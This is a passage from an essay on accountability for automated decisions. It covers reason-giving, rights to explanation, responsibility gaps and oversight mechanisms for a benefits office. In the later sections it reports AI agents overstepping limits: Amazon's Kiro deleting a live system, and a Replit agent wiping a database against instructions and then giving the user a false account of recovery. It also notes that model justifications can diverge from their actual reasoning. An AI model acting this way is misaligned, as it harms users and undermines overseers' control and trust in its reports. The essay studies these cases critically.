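But "unreasoned" authority could mean authority exercised without reasons or authority exercised for undisclosed reasons. The office that is never wrong has excellent reasons but doesn't share them. Mashaw draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argues that rational people want adequate reasons for what they do because their lives would otherwise make no sense to them. That explains why an official would want a reason for refusing a claim, but not why she must tell the claimant what it is.

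A defender could supply the missing argument by pointing to what the official asks of the claimant. The official claims to be right, and expects the claimant to accept the refusal and arrange her life around it. A mugger, by contrast, only wants his victim's money and doesn't care whether she agrees that he should have it. An official who won't explain a refusal is asking the claimant to agree with it without giving her a reason to.

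Critics have doubted that dignity can guide the design of procedures. Cass (1986), in *Due Process in the Administrative State*, reviews the book of the same name in which Mashaw first set out his theory at length. The book compares three ways for a court to judge a procedure: its likeness to the usual procedures for similar decisions, how well it minimises the cost of errors, and how well it respects people's dignity. Cass objects that claims to respect compete with one another, and nobody knows how to weight them. For example, a legislature that limits hearings is also respecting people, since it counts every citizen's vote equally. Courts that appeal to dignity therefore end up balancing interests, much as they do under *Mathews*. Mashaw concedes in the book, "I can specify no algorithm for the unimpeachable resolution of due process claims."

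The objection is serious for judges who want a rule. But dignity can still have weight, just as someone who has to balance honesty against kindness still has a reason to be honest. The objection also matters much less for a one-sentence explanation than for a tribunal.

Cost-benefit tests can also be more generous to claimants than their critics suggest. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that people find automated welfare decisions hard to challenge, and that cuts to legal services have left them with little hope of getting a lawyer. These changes may call for reweighing the *Mathews* factors, and a court that did so might well give claimants more protection, at least until the software became reliable.

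### Three rationales

Margot Kaminski, in *Binary Governance* (2019), distinguishes three rationales for regulating algorithmic decisions. The *instrumental* rationale is that regulation can correct errors and bias. The *dignitary* rationale is that automated decisions can treat a person as a bundle of data instead of as an individual. The *justificatory* rationale is that people who make decisions about others should be able to show that their grounds were acceptable. For instance, a lender might predict repayment more accurately by counting the debts of an applicant's friends, but the applicant could object to this even if the prediction was right. Kaminski recommends combining individual rights with oversight of whole systems, because neither serves all three rationales well alone.

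The instrumental rationale doesn't apply to an office that is never wrong. The dignitary rationale may still apply, but it doesn't clearly support giving reasons. If the problem is that the office has reduced the claimant to data, even a well-written explanation of how the software used the data won't help, and she would do better to ask for a human decision. The justificatory rationale is closer to a demand for reasons, and it requires some way of telling which grounds are acceptable.

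### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) proposes a justification for accountability. In his example, a bank refuses a customer a loan because of an automated credit score, and she asks the bank to justify its decision. The bank might point to the past success of its machine learning methods, to the science behind its psychometric test or, more fancifully, to divine providence. She might reject these answers because she doubts the methods, the science or the existence of God.

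The argument has six steps:

1. A bank that is accountable to its customer must give her a justification that she can assess.
2. Every automated decision system contains debatable assumptions. Some are about knowledge, such as whether a correlation is good enough evidence. Others are about values, such as whether it is fair to judge one person by how other people behaved.
3. Reasonable people disagree about these assumptions.
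4. If the bank's standards settle whether its justification is good enough, accountability becomes a rubber stamp.
5. If the customer's standards settle it, she can reject even an accurate and ethical system.
6. The bank should therefore be able to justify its system by principles that all reasonable people could accept.

The last step applies the idea of *public reason*, which philosophers developed to explain how a state can make binding rules for people who disagree about religion and morality. Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which the state could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine even if the Pope had direct access to God's will.

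Shared principles might include equality of opportunity and widely accepted scientific findings. The bank could explain where its data came from, how often its score is wrong, why it chose its threshold and what it did to avoid discrimination. The same principles limit what people can complain about. A tenant who used to find housing easily because landlords favoured his religion can't object when a new scoring system stops favouring it.

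Public reason gives less clear guidance about online lenders that consider how fast an applicant scrolls through their website or whether she uses capital letters correctly. Suppose both predict repayment. Some people think a reliable correlation is a fair basis for a decision, while others think a lender should consider only things that cause people to repay. Both views seem reasonable. If public reason excludes every assumption that reasonable people dispute, the lender can hardly use a predictive model. If it allows any correlation that statisticians can confirm, the lender can use scrolling speed. Binns deliberately leaves the content of the shared principles open, so his theory describes the kind of reason a lender should look for but doesn't settle cases like this.

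Public reason also doesn't establish that anyone has to tell the customer anything. A rule can be justifiable to every reasonable person even if nobody has ever explained it to them, and the income rules at the office that is never wrong may well be like that. Binns includes the duty to explain in his definition of accountability. He also argues, on practical grounds, that a company forced to account for its system has to spell out its goals and may discover that it is breaking the law, but a harm minimiser would agree with that. So public reason is a better guide to what the office should say than to whether it owes the claimant an explanation. To establish that it does, she still needs an argument like Mashaw's.

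### Private lenders

Public reason began as a limit on the state, which can force people to obey. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't force anyone to do anything, and a woman who declines to lend her neighbour £50 needn't justify her refusal by shared principles. Binns notes that some philosophers extend public reason to any exercise of decision-making power. He allows that governments may face stricter standards than companies, and that some choices are exempt. Few people object, for example, when dating sites sort people by gender and sexuality.

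Suppose a small religious lender won't finance pubs because its members think drinking is sinful. A publican can reasonably reject that belief. But if 20 other lenders will consider him, he has little to complain about, and the members have a fair claim to use their money as their faith requires. Now suppose that all 21 lenders buy their credit scores from one agency, which marks publicans down. The agency's assumptions now determine whether he can open a pub at all, much as a law would. The agency is as private as the religious lender, but the case for making it justify its assumptions by shared principles is far stronger, mainly, it seems, because the publican can't go elsewhere.

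Stewart gives three grounds for imposing duties on private companies: American law already makes lenders give reasons for refusing credit, people often have few alternatives, and companies benefit from finding their own errors. Existing law shows that such a duty is workable, but not that it is justified. The benefit to companies is instrumental. Of the three, only the lack of alternatives could explain why the publican is owed something.

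In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered a private company's duty to explain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her, but the agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency thought the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

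The Court connected this right to her rights to express her point of view and contest the decision. A harm minimiser can support such a right, even over a contract worth €10 a month, because the woman's next landlord or bank could also hold a bad score against her. The ruling shows that a legal system can require private companies to give individual explanations, but the Court did not have to decide whether the company would owe her one if there were nothing to contest. The Court's suggestion about different data also faces Pamuk's objection that such explanations don't show people whether a rule makes sense.

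### Planning and putting things right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right of this kind in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. Explanations help people plan. A claimant who knows that the office averages her income over three months can work out whether she would lose the benefit by taking a short contract. Explanations also help people spot mistakes and unfair rules and hold somebody responsible.

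A harm theorist can accept most of this, since people who can't plan or correct errors tend to end up worse off. At the office that is never wrong, the claimant already knows when she will qualify and there is no mistake to find, so she doesn't need an explanation to plan or to correct errors.

Vredenburgh's argument goes further than harm minimisation in two respects. She defends a *right*, so an office could not withhold a claimant's explanation merely because it makes few mistakes in other people's cases. She also includes people's values. A claimant who thinks it wrong to count money from a relative as income can't argue against the rule until she knows that the office applies it. But if a claimant has nothing to plan, correct or dispute, the argument entitles her to an explanation only because people in general need to be able to get one.

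*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents about Canada's visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit, and also finds that people cared about planning and correcting mistakes. The system sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity and can find some applicants eligible automatically, but only an officer can refuse an application. In its published impact assessment, the immigration department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Reviewers at Canada's National Research Council praised the transparency of its simple decision-tree model.

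Applicants saw little of that transparency. One post described a friend who had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. An officer refused him a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". He couldn't tell from this reason how much money would have been enough. Other applicants compared bank balances, passports and family ties with strangers to guess what officers wanted. Das and colleagues point out that this works better for ordinary cases than for unusual ones. It may also tempt applicants to misrepresent themselves, which gives officers more to check.

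The study can't show how common these experiences are. It collected about 3,200 posts, but only about 5% fell into the three groups specifically about temporary visas, and people with a baffling refusal have more reason to post. Officers wrote the refusals, so software didn't cause their vagueness. Still, the department had explained its system in some detail to auditors and the public, while applicants had to guess why they were refused. The applicants rarely disputed the officers' right to refuse them. They mostly wanted to know how to succeed next time, which fits Vredenburgh's account better than Mashaw's.

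Stewart proposes *evidentiary rights*, which would let someone turned down by an algorithm ask to test the version of the software that assessed her. She could make up to 50 queries, changing her details and seeing the result, but would never see the software's inner workings. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to justify the difference. She chooses which changes to test, whereas under the Court of Justice's approach the company could choose which changes to tell her about.

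Stewart's survey of legal disputes offers some support for prioritising evidence over explanation. People who had evidence won 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost. Four cases prove very little, and his method may exaggerate the contrast. In borderline cases he counted people as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people probably had stronger cases to begin with.

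A company could also make its software behave better during tests than in real use, so Stewart wants regulators to carry out unannounced checks. The proposal is attractive mainly because it would expose errors and discrimination. At the office that is never wrong, every test would confirm the refusal. But the claimant would have tested the decision herself instead of relying on a letter she can't check, which is closer to the respect Mashaw has in mind.

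### How the software decided and why the decision is right

An official can answer "why did you refuse me?" by describing how the software reached its result or by showing that the result was correct. Suppose the software gave some weight to the claimant's postcode, because people in her area often have a second job. She couldn't work out from a precise account of that weight whether her income was above the limit. She would learn more from a letter that added up her payslips, even if the software never added them up that way.

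Some philosophers conclude that people need justifications but don't also need transparency about how a system works. They argue that software often relies on proxies, and that knowing the proxies doesn't help anyone see whether a decision is right. An office could therefore use one program to decide claims and another to write the justifications. If a refusal was wrong, its justification would probably have to include a factual error or bad reasoning, which an official could notice.

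This is persuasive when only the correctness of the decision matters, but less so when people also care about how the office treated them. Suppose the office refuses a casual worker because her average income over three months is too high, and approves a salaried worker because his income last month was low enough. If the office had applied the same test to both, they would have got the same answer. Each letter gives a reasonable justification, but the office is using two rules, and the casual worker can't tell from her letter that she got the less favourable one. An auditor could find the inconsistency by comparing many letters, but she would then depend on the auditor to discover that she had a complaint.

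Fluent AI models make this problem more pressing. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. To compare the reasoning a model produced before its answer with the justification it gave afterwards, they asked critical questions about each and had two AI models score the replies. The models defended their reasoning better than their justifications. Every model the researchers could compare used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning for at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

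A different type of argument isn't necessarily false, and the two models that did the scoring were also among the nine tested. The reasoning a model displays may also not show what produced its answer. Even so, an office that asked a model to write its refusal letters could not assume that the letters gave the real grounds for its decisions. The Court of Justice's wording is better here because it requires an account of what the company actually did with a person's data. A claimant who receives a sound argument that played no part in the decision learns that the refusal can be defended, but not why the office refused her.

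### Being heard after the decision

In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) argues that taking part in a decision has a value that doesn't reduce to better results or a feeling of satisfaction. An experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), helps to separate these three. They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some students could express their views before the experimenter set the goal, others could do so only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say.

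The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, those who spoke afterwards judged it less fair, and those who had no say judged it least fair. The students' sense of control accounted for only part of the effect of having a voice.

The experiment is good evidence that people value being heard for more than the chance to get their way. Students working towards a goal in a laboratory had little at stake, so the effect might be much larger or smaller for someone who had lost her income. A harm minimiser can also use the result, by counting the sense of fairness among a hearing's benefits.

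Wanting a hearing doesn't show that someone is owed one, since people can want things they have no right to. A manager who installed a comment box and threw the comments away might make claimants feel better treated, much as a sham audit can win their trust. Solum holds that such satisfaction can't make a decision legitimate, though it may make people more willing to comply. If the comment box wrongs claimants, they must be owed something besides the feeling of having been heard.

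### Reasons that cannot change the result

A sceptic could say that a right to reasons is worthless when the reasons can't change the result. The claimant would read her letter and perhaps attend a hearing, but she would still be refused and would have gained only a formality.

However, an explanation can matter even to someone who can do nothing with it. Suppose a man dies during an operation and his daughter asks the surgeon what happened. She doesn't intend to sue, and the answer won't prevent another death. If the surgeon knows the answer and refuses to tell her, he treats her badly, because her father's death is important in her life and the surgeon was responsible for the operation. A refusal of benefits is less serious than a death, but officials made the decision and expect the claimant to live with it, so they should also tell her the reason for it.

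A hearing needs a different defence, because it invites the claimant to argue for another result. If the tribunal will ignore whatever she says, the invitation is dishonest and the sceptic is right to call the hearing empty. But a tribunal can also leave a refusal in place because it listened and found nothing wrong. At the office that is never wrong, the tribunal would have overturned the refusal if the claimant had shown that she qualified, but she couldn't show this because she didn't qualify. Similarly, a teacher who re-marks an essay and confirms the grade has done something different from one who only pretends to read it, although the student gets the same grade.

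Solum's account of legitimacy suggests why this difference matters. Courts make mistakes but expect the losing side to obey anyway. He asks how someone can have a duty to comply with a judgment she has good reason to think is wrong. Telling her that the judgment is accurate won't help, since that is what she disputes. Solum answers that a judgment can bind her only if she had a meaningful opportunity to take part, whether or not she used it. He compares this to legislation. A benevolent dictator might pass excellent laws, including ones the people would have voted for, but the laws would still lack legitimacy because the people had no say.

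The comparison is imperfect, because voters share in making a law, while a claimant can only put her case to whoever decides it. Solum's question also arises only for someone with good reason to believe that the decision was wrong. A claimant who knew that the office never made mistakes would have no such reason, but no one dealing with a real office knows that. She has only the officials' assurance that they were right, and she cannot test it without their reasons or a chance to reply.

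These arguments support giving the claimant a truthful explanation and access to someone who can correct the decision if she shows that it is wrong. They offer much less guidance on how elaborate the hearing should be. At an office that hardly ever makes mistakes, a short phone call with an official who is willing to reconsider might satisfy them. To justify a full tribunal, the claimant would also have to point to the mistakes it might catch.

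## Responsibility and blame

Someone whose claim was wrongly refused may want an explanation and her money. If an official used the software knowing it was faulty, she may also want that official to answer for it. Two arguments for holding the official to account don't depend on preventing future mistakes. One is that wrongdoers deserve a penalty. The other is that people owe each other basic regard, and anyone who denies it to someone has to answer to that person.

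### Resentment

Suppose two benefits offices buy software that misreads casual workers' wages, and each wrongly refuses a woman £1,500. At the first office, the manager had tested the software thoroughly, and no reasonable test would have found the fault. At the second, engineers had warned the manager about the fault, but she switched the software on anyway to meet a savings target. Both women lose the same amount, but only the woman at the second office has good reason to resent her treatment.

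Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, argued that reactions such as resentment depend on what people believe about each other's attitudes. If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help her or out of contempt. She will feel a resentment in the second case that she won't feel in the first, and the amount of harm can't explain the difference.

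Some excuses, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", suggest that an injury did not come from disregard. The unlucky manager has an excuse of this kind. Others, such as "he's only a child", suggest that the person is not someone to resent at all. People then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They think about how to manage, treat or train the person, and can't quarrel with him even if they can fight him. Strawson had human beings in mind, but the objective attitude seems the only sensible one to take towards the office's software, because staff can repair it or switch it off but gain nothing by resenting it.

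Strawson accepted that blame and punishment help regulate behaviour, but he thought his opponents left out "something vital" by justifying them on that ground alone. In his view, these practices also express what members of a moral community demand of one another. A harm minimiser could reply that attitudes such as resentment are useful too, since people take more care if they expect to be resented. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their results. This reading has to be reconciled with his claim that the whole framework of attitudes neither needs nor permits a justification from outside.

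Even if Strawson is right about human nature, it doesn't follow that institutions should act on resentment. People also naturally favour their relatives, and public offices rightly forbid officials to do so. A defender of accountability has to show that a resentful person is sometimes asking for something she is owed.

### Standing to demand an answer

The philosopher Stephen Darwall tried to show this with an example in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). A woman whose foot a man is standing on could point out that her pain is bad, which gives anyone a reason to help end it. She could also demand that he move because it is her foot and he has no right to stand on it. That demand relies on her authority to make it. Similarly, a claimant can tell the ministry that bad software wastes money, but she can also demand an explanation from the reckless manager. An explanation given only to the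 ministry would not meet her demand.

Gary Watson described accountability as one of two faces of responsibility. An action is attributable to a person if it is properly hers. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Watson thought that holding her responsible also involves a social setting in which people demand certain conduct and "respond adversely" when they don't get it. The reckless manager is accountable in this sense even if no forum exists to question her, but she would not be accountable in Bovens's sense.

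David Shoemaker also treats accountability as one kind of responsibility among several, and distinguishes it from answerability. Angela Smith thinks a single idea covers them all, that a responsible person is someone others can intelligibly ask for her reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts Smith's definition of answerability and distinguishes being answerable from being a fitting target of blame. The claimant can demand the manager's reasons before anyone knows whether the manager is to blame.

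Desert is a different basis for accountability. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to their culpability because they deserve to. This view conflicts with harm minimisation, which counts the wrongdoer's suffering as a harm. It also differs from Darwall's view. If the ministry secretly fined the reckless manager, she might get what she deserved, but the claimant would still have no answer.

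### Four barriers

In 1979 an IBM presentation included a slide, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces, stating that "a computer can never be held accountable". The slide concluded that computers must never make management decisions. Helen Nissenbaum worried in 1996 that people were using computers to avoid answering for their own decisions. Following Feinberg, she held that someone is to blame for a harm if her faulty action caused it, and that she is accountable if she steps forward to answer for it. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to this, which she, A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer updated for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

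- *Many hands.* The problem that Bovens describes is worse with machine learning, because developers often build on models that another company has already trained for general use. If such a model turns out to be biased in a particular job, its maker may have said too little about its proper uses, or the buyer may have ignored what the maker said.
- *Bugs.* Programmers can present errors as an inevitable feature of software. With machine learning this is more plausible, because even a good model makes some mistakes.
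- *The computer as scapegoat.* People can blame the computer, which has no moral agency. If engineers promise that a model will detect tumours with 94% accuracy and it does, they can treat each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But people decided that 94% was good enough.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming liability for what it does. They may refuse to let auditors examine it because it is a trade secret, or blame its users for accidents.

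Air Canada tried a version of the scapegoat defence. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how a customer, Jake Moffatt, followed incorrect advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.

Companies can also make a person the scapegoat. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro responded to a software defect by deleting and rebuilding a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed it to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, since they also report that Amazon had not extended its two-person approval rule for engineers to the agent, and somebody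 could have done so. Amazon may have blamed the wrong person, but the case doesn't show there was nobody to blame. The official who signs automated refusals at a benefits office is in a similar position to the engineer, because her signature makes her easy to blame for software she neither chose nor understands.

### When nobody is to blame

Nissenbaum's barriers make blameworthy people hard to find. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that sometimes there may be no one to blame. The maker and operator of a machine that learns can't in principle predict what it will do, so he concluded that it would be wrong to hold them responsible for what it does. Society would have to stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

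Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* distinguishes a gap in compensation from a gap in retribution. If a robot injures someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, the victim may be unable to prove negligence. Lawmakers can close the compensation gap by making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or by setting up a public insurance fund.

Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people base punishment on blameworthiness more than on deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will want retribution, but there may be nobody who deserves to be punished. Robots lack the moral capacities that would make them blameworthy, and their makers may have had too little control over them to deserve punishment.

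Danaher describes a mismatch between what people want and what retributive theories permit, without objecting to robots because of it. The experiments support his prediction that people will want to punish someone, but they can't show that it would be a loss if nobody deserved punishment.

### A harm paid for in full

To test whether anything besides harm matters, suppose the reckless manager's office settles with the claimant. An insurer pays the claimant the missing £1,500 with interest, plus enough for her distress that she considers herself as well off as if the mistake had never happened. The office replaces the software and the manager retires, so the same thing won't happen again. But the manager has never said why she ignored the engineers' warning, and nobody has asked her.

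A harm minimiser should be satisfied. The claimant might still want to know what happened, so suppose someone sends her the manager's emails, which show that the manager knew about the fault and cared more about the savings target. She now has the money and the facts, but neither the manager nor the office has responded to the charge that they wronged her. For all she knows, the office thinks that risking her rent was a reasonable way to save money and regards the settlement as part of the cost.

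Strawson's remarks on forgiveness help explain why an insurer's payment doesn't settle the question of blame. Someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that others could properly resent the attitude behind her action, and she repudiates that attitude. An insurer that pays compensation does neither. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* draws a similar distinction between liable people, who step forward to compensate victims, and accountable people, who step forward to answer for what happened.

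If the unlucky manager's office had made the same payment, it would have been an almost complete response. The claimant might appreciate an expression of regret, but she could not complain of disregard. Since the loss and compensation are the same in both cases, whatever the payment leaves out in the reckless manager's case must have something to do with the wrong.

The example is not decisive. People who feel that something is missing may be thinking of ordinary offices, where managers who never have to answer for a mistake tend to repeat it. The claimant might also be happy to take the money and forget about the manager, and nobody should make her attend a hearing. Even if she is owed an answer, it may not be worth much public money. A £500,000 inquiry would use money that could repay 333 people who had each lost £1,500.

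### Whether a gap would matter

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist without much concern, and those who find them worrying.

Daniel Tigard is among those who doubt that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he presents moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new technologies. When something goes wrong, people can respond to an AI system in some of the ways they respond to one another, such as asking it for an explanation, restricting what it may do and correcting it.

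But these responses can be part of the objective attitude, and an AI system's explanation is not always reliable. Medsker and Virmani describe how a coding agent from Replit wiped a customer's database in 2025, despite instructions not to touch it. When the customer, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly replied that the usual method would not work. Replit's chief executive later announced new safeguards. Lemkin could question the agent, but he needed the people who ran the company to answer for the agent's design.

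Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps are supposed to occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She can't predict its movements, but if it injures bystanders, she is to blame for her carelessness. Anyone who uses a machine recklessly or to cause harm on purpose is also to blame. A gap could therefore occur only when everyone took due care, and Königs thinks nobody has explained clearly how a machine's autonomy would remove responsibility in those cases.

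Königs also doubts that a responsibility gap would be a problem. Some people fear that developers will be careless if nobody can blame them, but people can still blame developers who are careless. Robert Sparrow argued that killing enemies with autonomous weapons is disrespectful if nobody is responsible for their deaths. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as putting up monuments, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message. He also finds it odd to wish that more people were blameworthy in order to satisfy those who want someone to blame.

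This is persuasive as a reply to Danaher. Strawson's theory even supports it, because if nobody showed any disregard, there is nothing to resent. The woman at the unlucky manager's office has suffered a misfortune, and punishing someone for it would be unjust.

This argument is less persuasive as a reason not to worry about accountability. Königs defines responsibility as being open to justified praise or blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the gap is a set of problems, and culpability is only one of them. Others include people's inability to explain to one another what a system did, and officials' inability to explain it to the public. These can remain even when everyone agrees that nobody is to blame. According to *Responsibility gaps and technology*, a key question in the wider dispute is how much importance to give to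 attitudes such as resentment.

Königs also concedes that when people use AI, it may be especially hard to work out who is responsible and how much care they should have taken. He calls this a problem of knowledge, because someone may be to blame even if nobody can identify them. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap, partly to treat problems of knowledge separately. But a claimant can't distinguish such problems from cases where nobody is to blame. She knows only that the software got her income wrong, and she can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or reckless until somebody questions the manager. Her uncertainty is a better argument for a forum than the possibility that nobody is to blame.

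### Answering without being blamed

Baum and colleagues discuss who should answer for AI agents, which take many small actions that nobody checks individually. In their main example, the head of a research group uses an agent to handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, and in one scenario it declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. The head didn't make any of those decisions, but she wrote the agent's instructions and it was her job to look after her students. Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to answer to the student.

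The supervisor might *justify* what happened by arguing that the agent was right to put more urgent work first. She might *excuse* it by admitting that her instructions should have protected supervision meetings but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known this. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent chose which meetings to decline.

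Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harms they had no chance to foresee, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing them. Baum and colleagues reply with an argument from Maximilian Kiener, a co-author. The head of the group could have taken precautions earlier against harms of this type, even if she couldn't foresee this one. She is therefore strictly answerable, meaning that she owes an answer whether or not she was at fault. The company that supplied the agent may be fully answerable too, since one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. On this view, AI tends to produce too many people who owe an answer, and the practical problem is deciding whom to question first.

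This gives the claimant at the unlucky manager's office someone to question without pretending that anyone wronged her, but she can demand less. The manager can describe the tests she ran, say she is sorry and leave with her reputation intact. Her answer is worth having, partly because it lets the claimant check that the manager really was unlucky, but the manager has no wrongdoing to repudiate.

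The theory also needs more work before it applies to a benefits office. It covers one person who supervises one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues leave aside institutional supervisors. An office would have to decide who answers for it. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system has already caused if they declare that they take responsibility for it. A new head of the office could do this for her predecessor's mistakes. But an office could also give the job of taking responsibility for everything to someone who knew nothing about the software and lost nothing by apologising for it.

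### What a regulator can deliver

A regulator with the right powers can make the reckless manager attend a hearing, obtain the engineers' warning and ask her the claimant's questions. It can publish her replies and judge whether they justify or excuse what she did. So it can provide answerability fairly well, though it can't make her honest, and her lawyers may advise her to say as little as possible.

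A regulator's power to blame a manager is more limited. It can condemn her conduct publicly and perhaps fine her, which expresses disapproval on the public's behalf. It can't make her regret what she did or forgive her on the claimant's behalf. If it fines her office instead, taxpayers bear the cost. It should also hear her reasons before condemning her, since otherwise it can't fairly tell whether she was reckless or unlucky.

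Responsibility justifies inquiries better than it justifies other accountability mechanisms. Australia's royal commission publicly questioned former ministers and senior officials about Robodebt years after the scheme had ended. Even if every victim had already been fully compensated and no government would ever try such a scheme again, the commission would still have had a reason to ask them why they did it.

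Lawsuits can make someone answer for a wrong when the court has to decide fault, because the defendant then has to defend her conduct. They do this less well if she settles without admitting anything. Strict liability and insurance funds, which Danaher recommends for closing the compensation gap, can pay victims quickly because nobody has to prove fault, but for the same reason they don't hold anyone to account for a wrong.

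This argument gives little support to routine audits. An auditor can sample two thousand refusals without suspecting anyone, and if she finds no errors, there is nobody to blame. Her files might later prove that a reckless manager had been warned, but an office needs some other reason to pay for audits in years when nobody has done anything wrong.

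## Whether the justifications fit together

Defenders of accountability often turn to another of the six families of justification when one doesn't apply. For example, a benefits office that can't justify routine audits by pointing to wrongdoing can still point to the errors the audits find, or to the evidence they give the ministry. This is reasonable if the families form a single case for accountability. Otherwise, a mechanism that looks well supported may only have several groups of supporters who want different things from it.

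### Three tests of coherence

Justifications can fit together in three senses:

- *Logical consistency:* they can all be true at once.
- *Agreement on mechanisms:* they recommend the same arrangements.
- *A common source:* one deeper value explains why each of them matters.

The six families of justification are consistent with one another. An appeal can both reduce harm and give a claimant something she is owed, so only the claim that minimising harm is the *only* ground for accountability contradicts the rest. But consistent reasons can still support incompatible actions, just as a doctor may have good reason to stay with one patient and equally good reason to go to another.

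Passing one of the other two tests doesn't guarantee passing both. People can agree to give up meat for unrelated reasons, such as their health, concern for animals or the climate. Two parents who both care only about their son's happiness can disagree about which school to send him to.

Control is one possible common source of the justifications. Cranefield and Oren conclude from earlier research that accountability between people seems to be mainly about control, although it also spreads knowledge and builds trust. But control can't explain everything in the six families, because a daughter who asks a surgeon how her father died may not want to control the surgeon.

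### Five mechanisms at the benefits office

Agreement is easiest to test on particular mechanisms. Suppose the benefits office is considering five:

- a *confidential audit*, in which experts examine the software and report only to the office and its regulator
- a *public register*, which lists each automated system, its purpose and the official in charge of it
- a *personal explanation*, which gives each refused claimant the true grounds for the decision
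- an *appeal* to a tribunal that can replace the decision
- *strict liability*, under which the office compensates anyone it wrongly refuses, whether or not an official was at fault.

In the table, "for" means a family gives a reason to adopt the mechanism, and "neutral" means it gives little reason either way. "Mixed" means it supports only part of the mechanism, or its support depends on the facts.

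| | Harm | Assurance | Trust | Governance | Reasons owed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | For | For | Neutral | Mixed | Neutral | Neutral |
| Public register | Neutral | Neutral | Mixed | For | Neutral | For |
| Personal explanation | For | Neutral | For | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| Appeal | Mixed | Neutral | Mixed | For | For | Neutral |
| Strict liability | For | Neutral | Neutral | Mixed | Neutral | Mixed |

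The confidential audit can find widespread faults and gives the regulator evidence, and staff may speak more frankly than they would in a public audit. Someone who wants voters to control the office would welcome the regulator's involvement but oppose the secrecy. A claimant whose claim was refused would learn nothing from the audit about her own case.

The public register lets journalists and members of parliament discover that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but it is much less useful to the claimant. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, argues that register entries give affected people little insight into how decisions are made or how to challenge harms. Without further scrutiny, a register may superficially maintain public trust but risk eroding it over time.

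A personal explanation probably increases trust more than making the algorithm accessible does. *Explaining why the computer says no* describes experiments about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, in which explaining the algorithm had the stronger effect on trust.

It is less clear whether appeals increase trust. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit. They told some participants that people could seek redress if they felt the system had unfairly rejected their claim. Those participants believed this, but the information made no statistically significant difference to their willingness to let AI decide claims. The researchers measured preferences for AI, so a right of appeal might still make people trust the office more.

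Strict liability deters errors and compensates claimants, but an office with a large budget can pay the damages and continue as before, without anyone answering for a wrong.

None of the five mechanisms is supported by every family of justifications, but families more often give no reason for or against a mechanism than a reason against it. If the office could afford only one, a harm minimiser would probably choose the audit, and someone who thinks claimants are owed reasons would choose the explanation or the appeal. With enough money, the office could adopt all five and satisfy both, but no amount of money would resolve two other conflicts.

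### Candour that lowers trust

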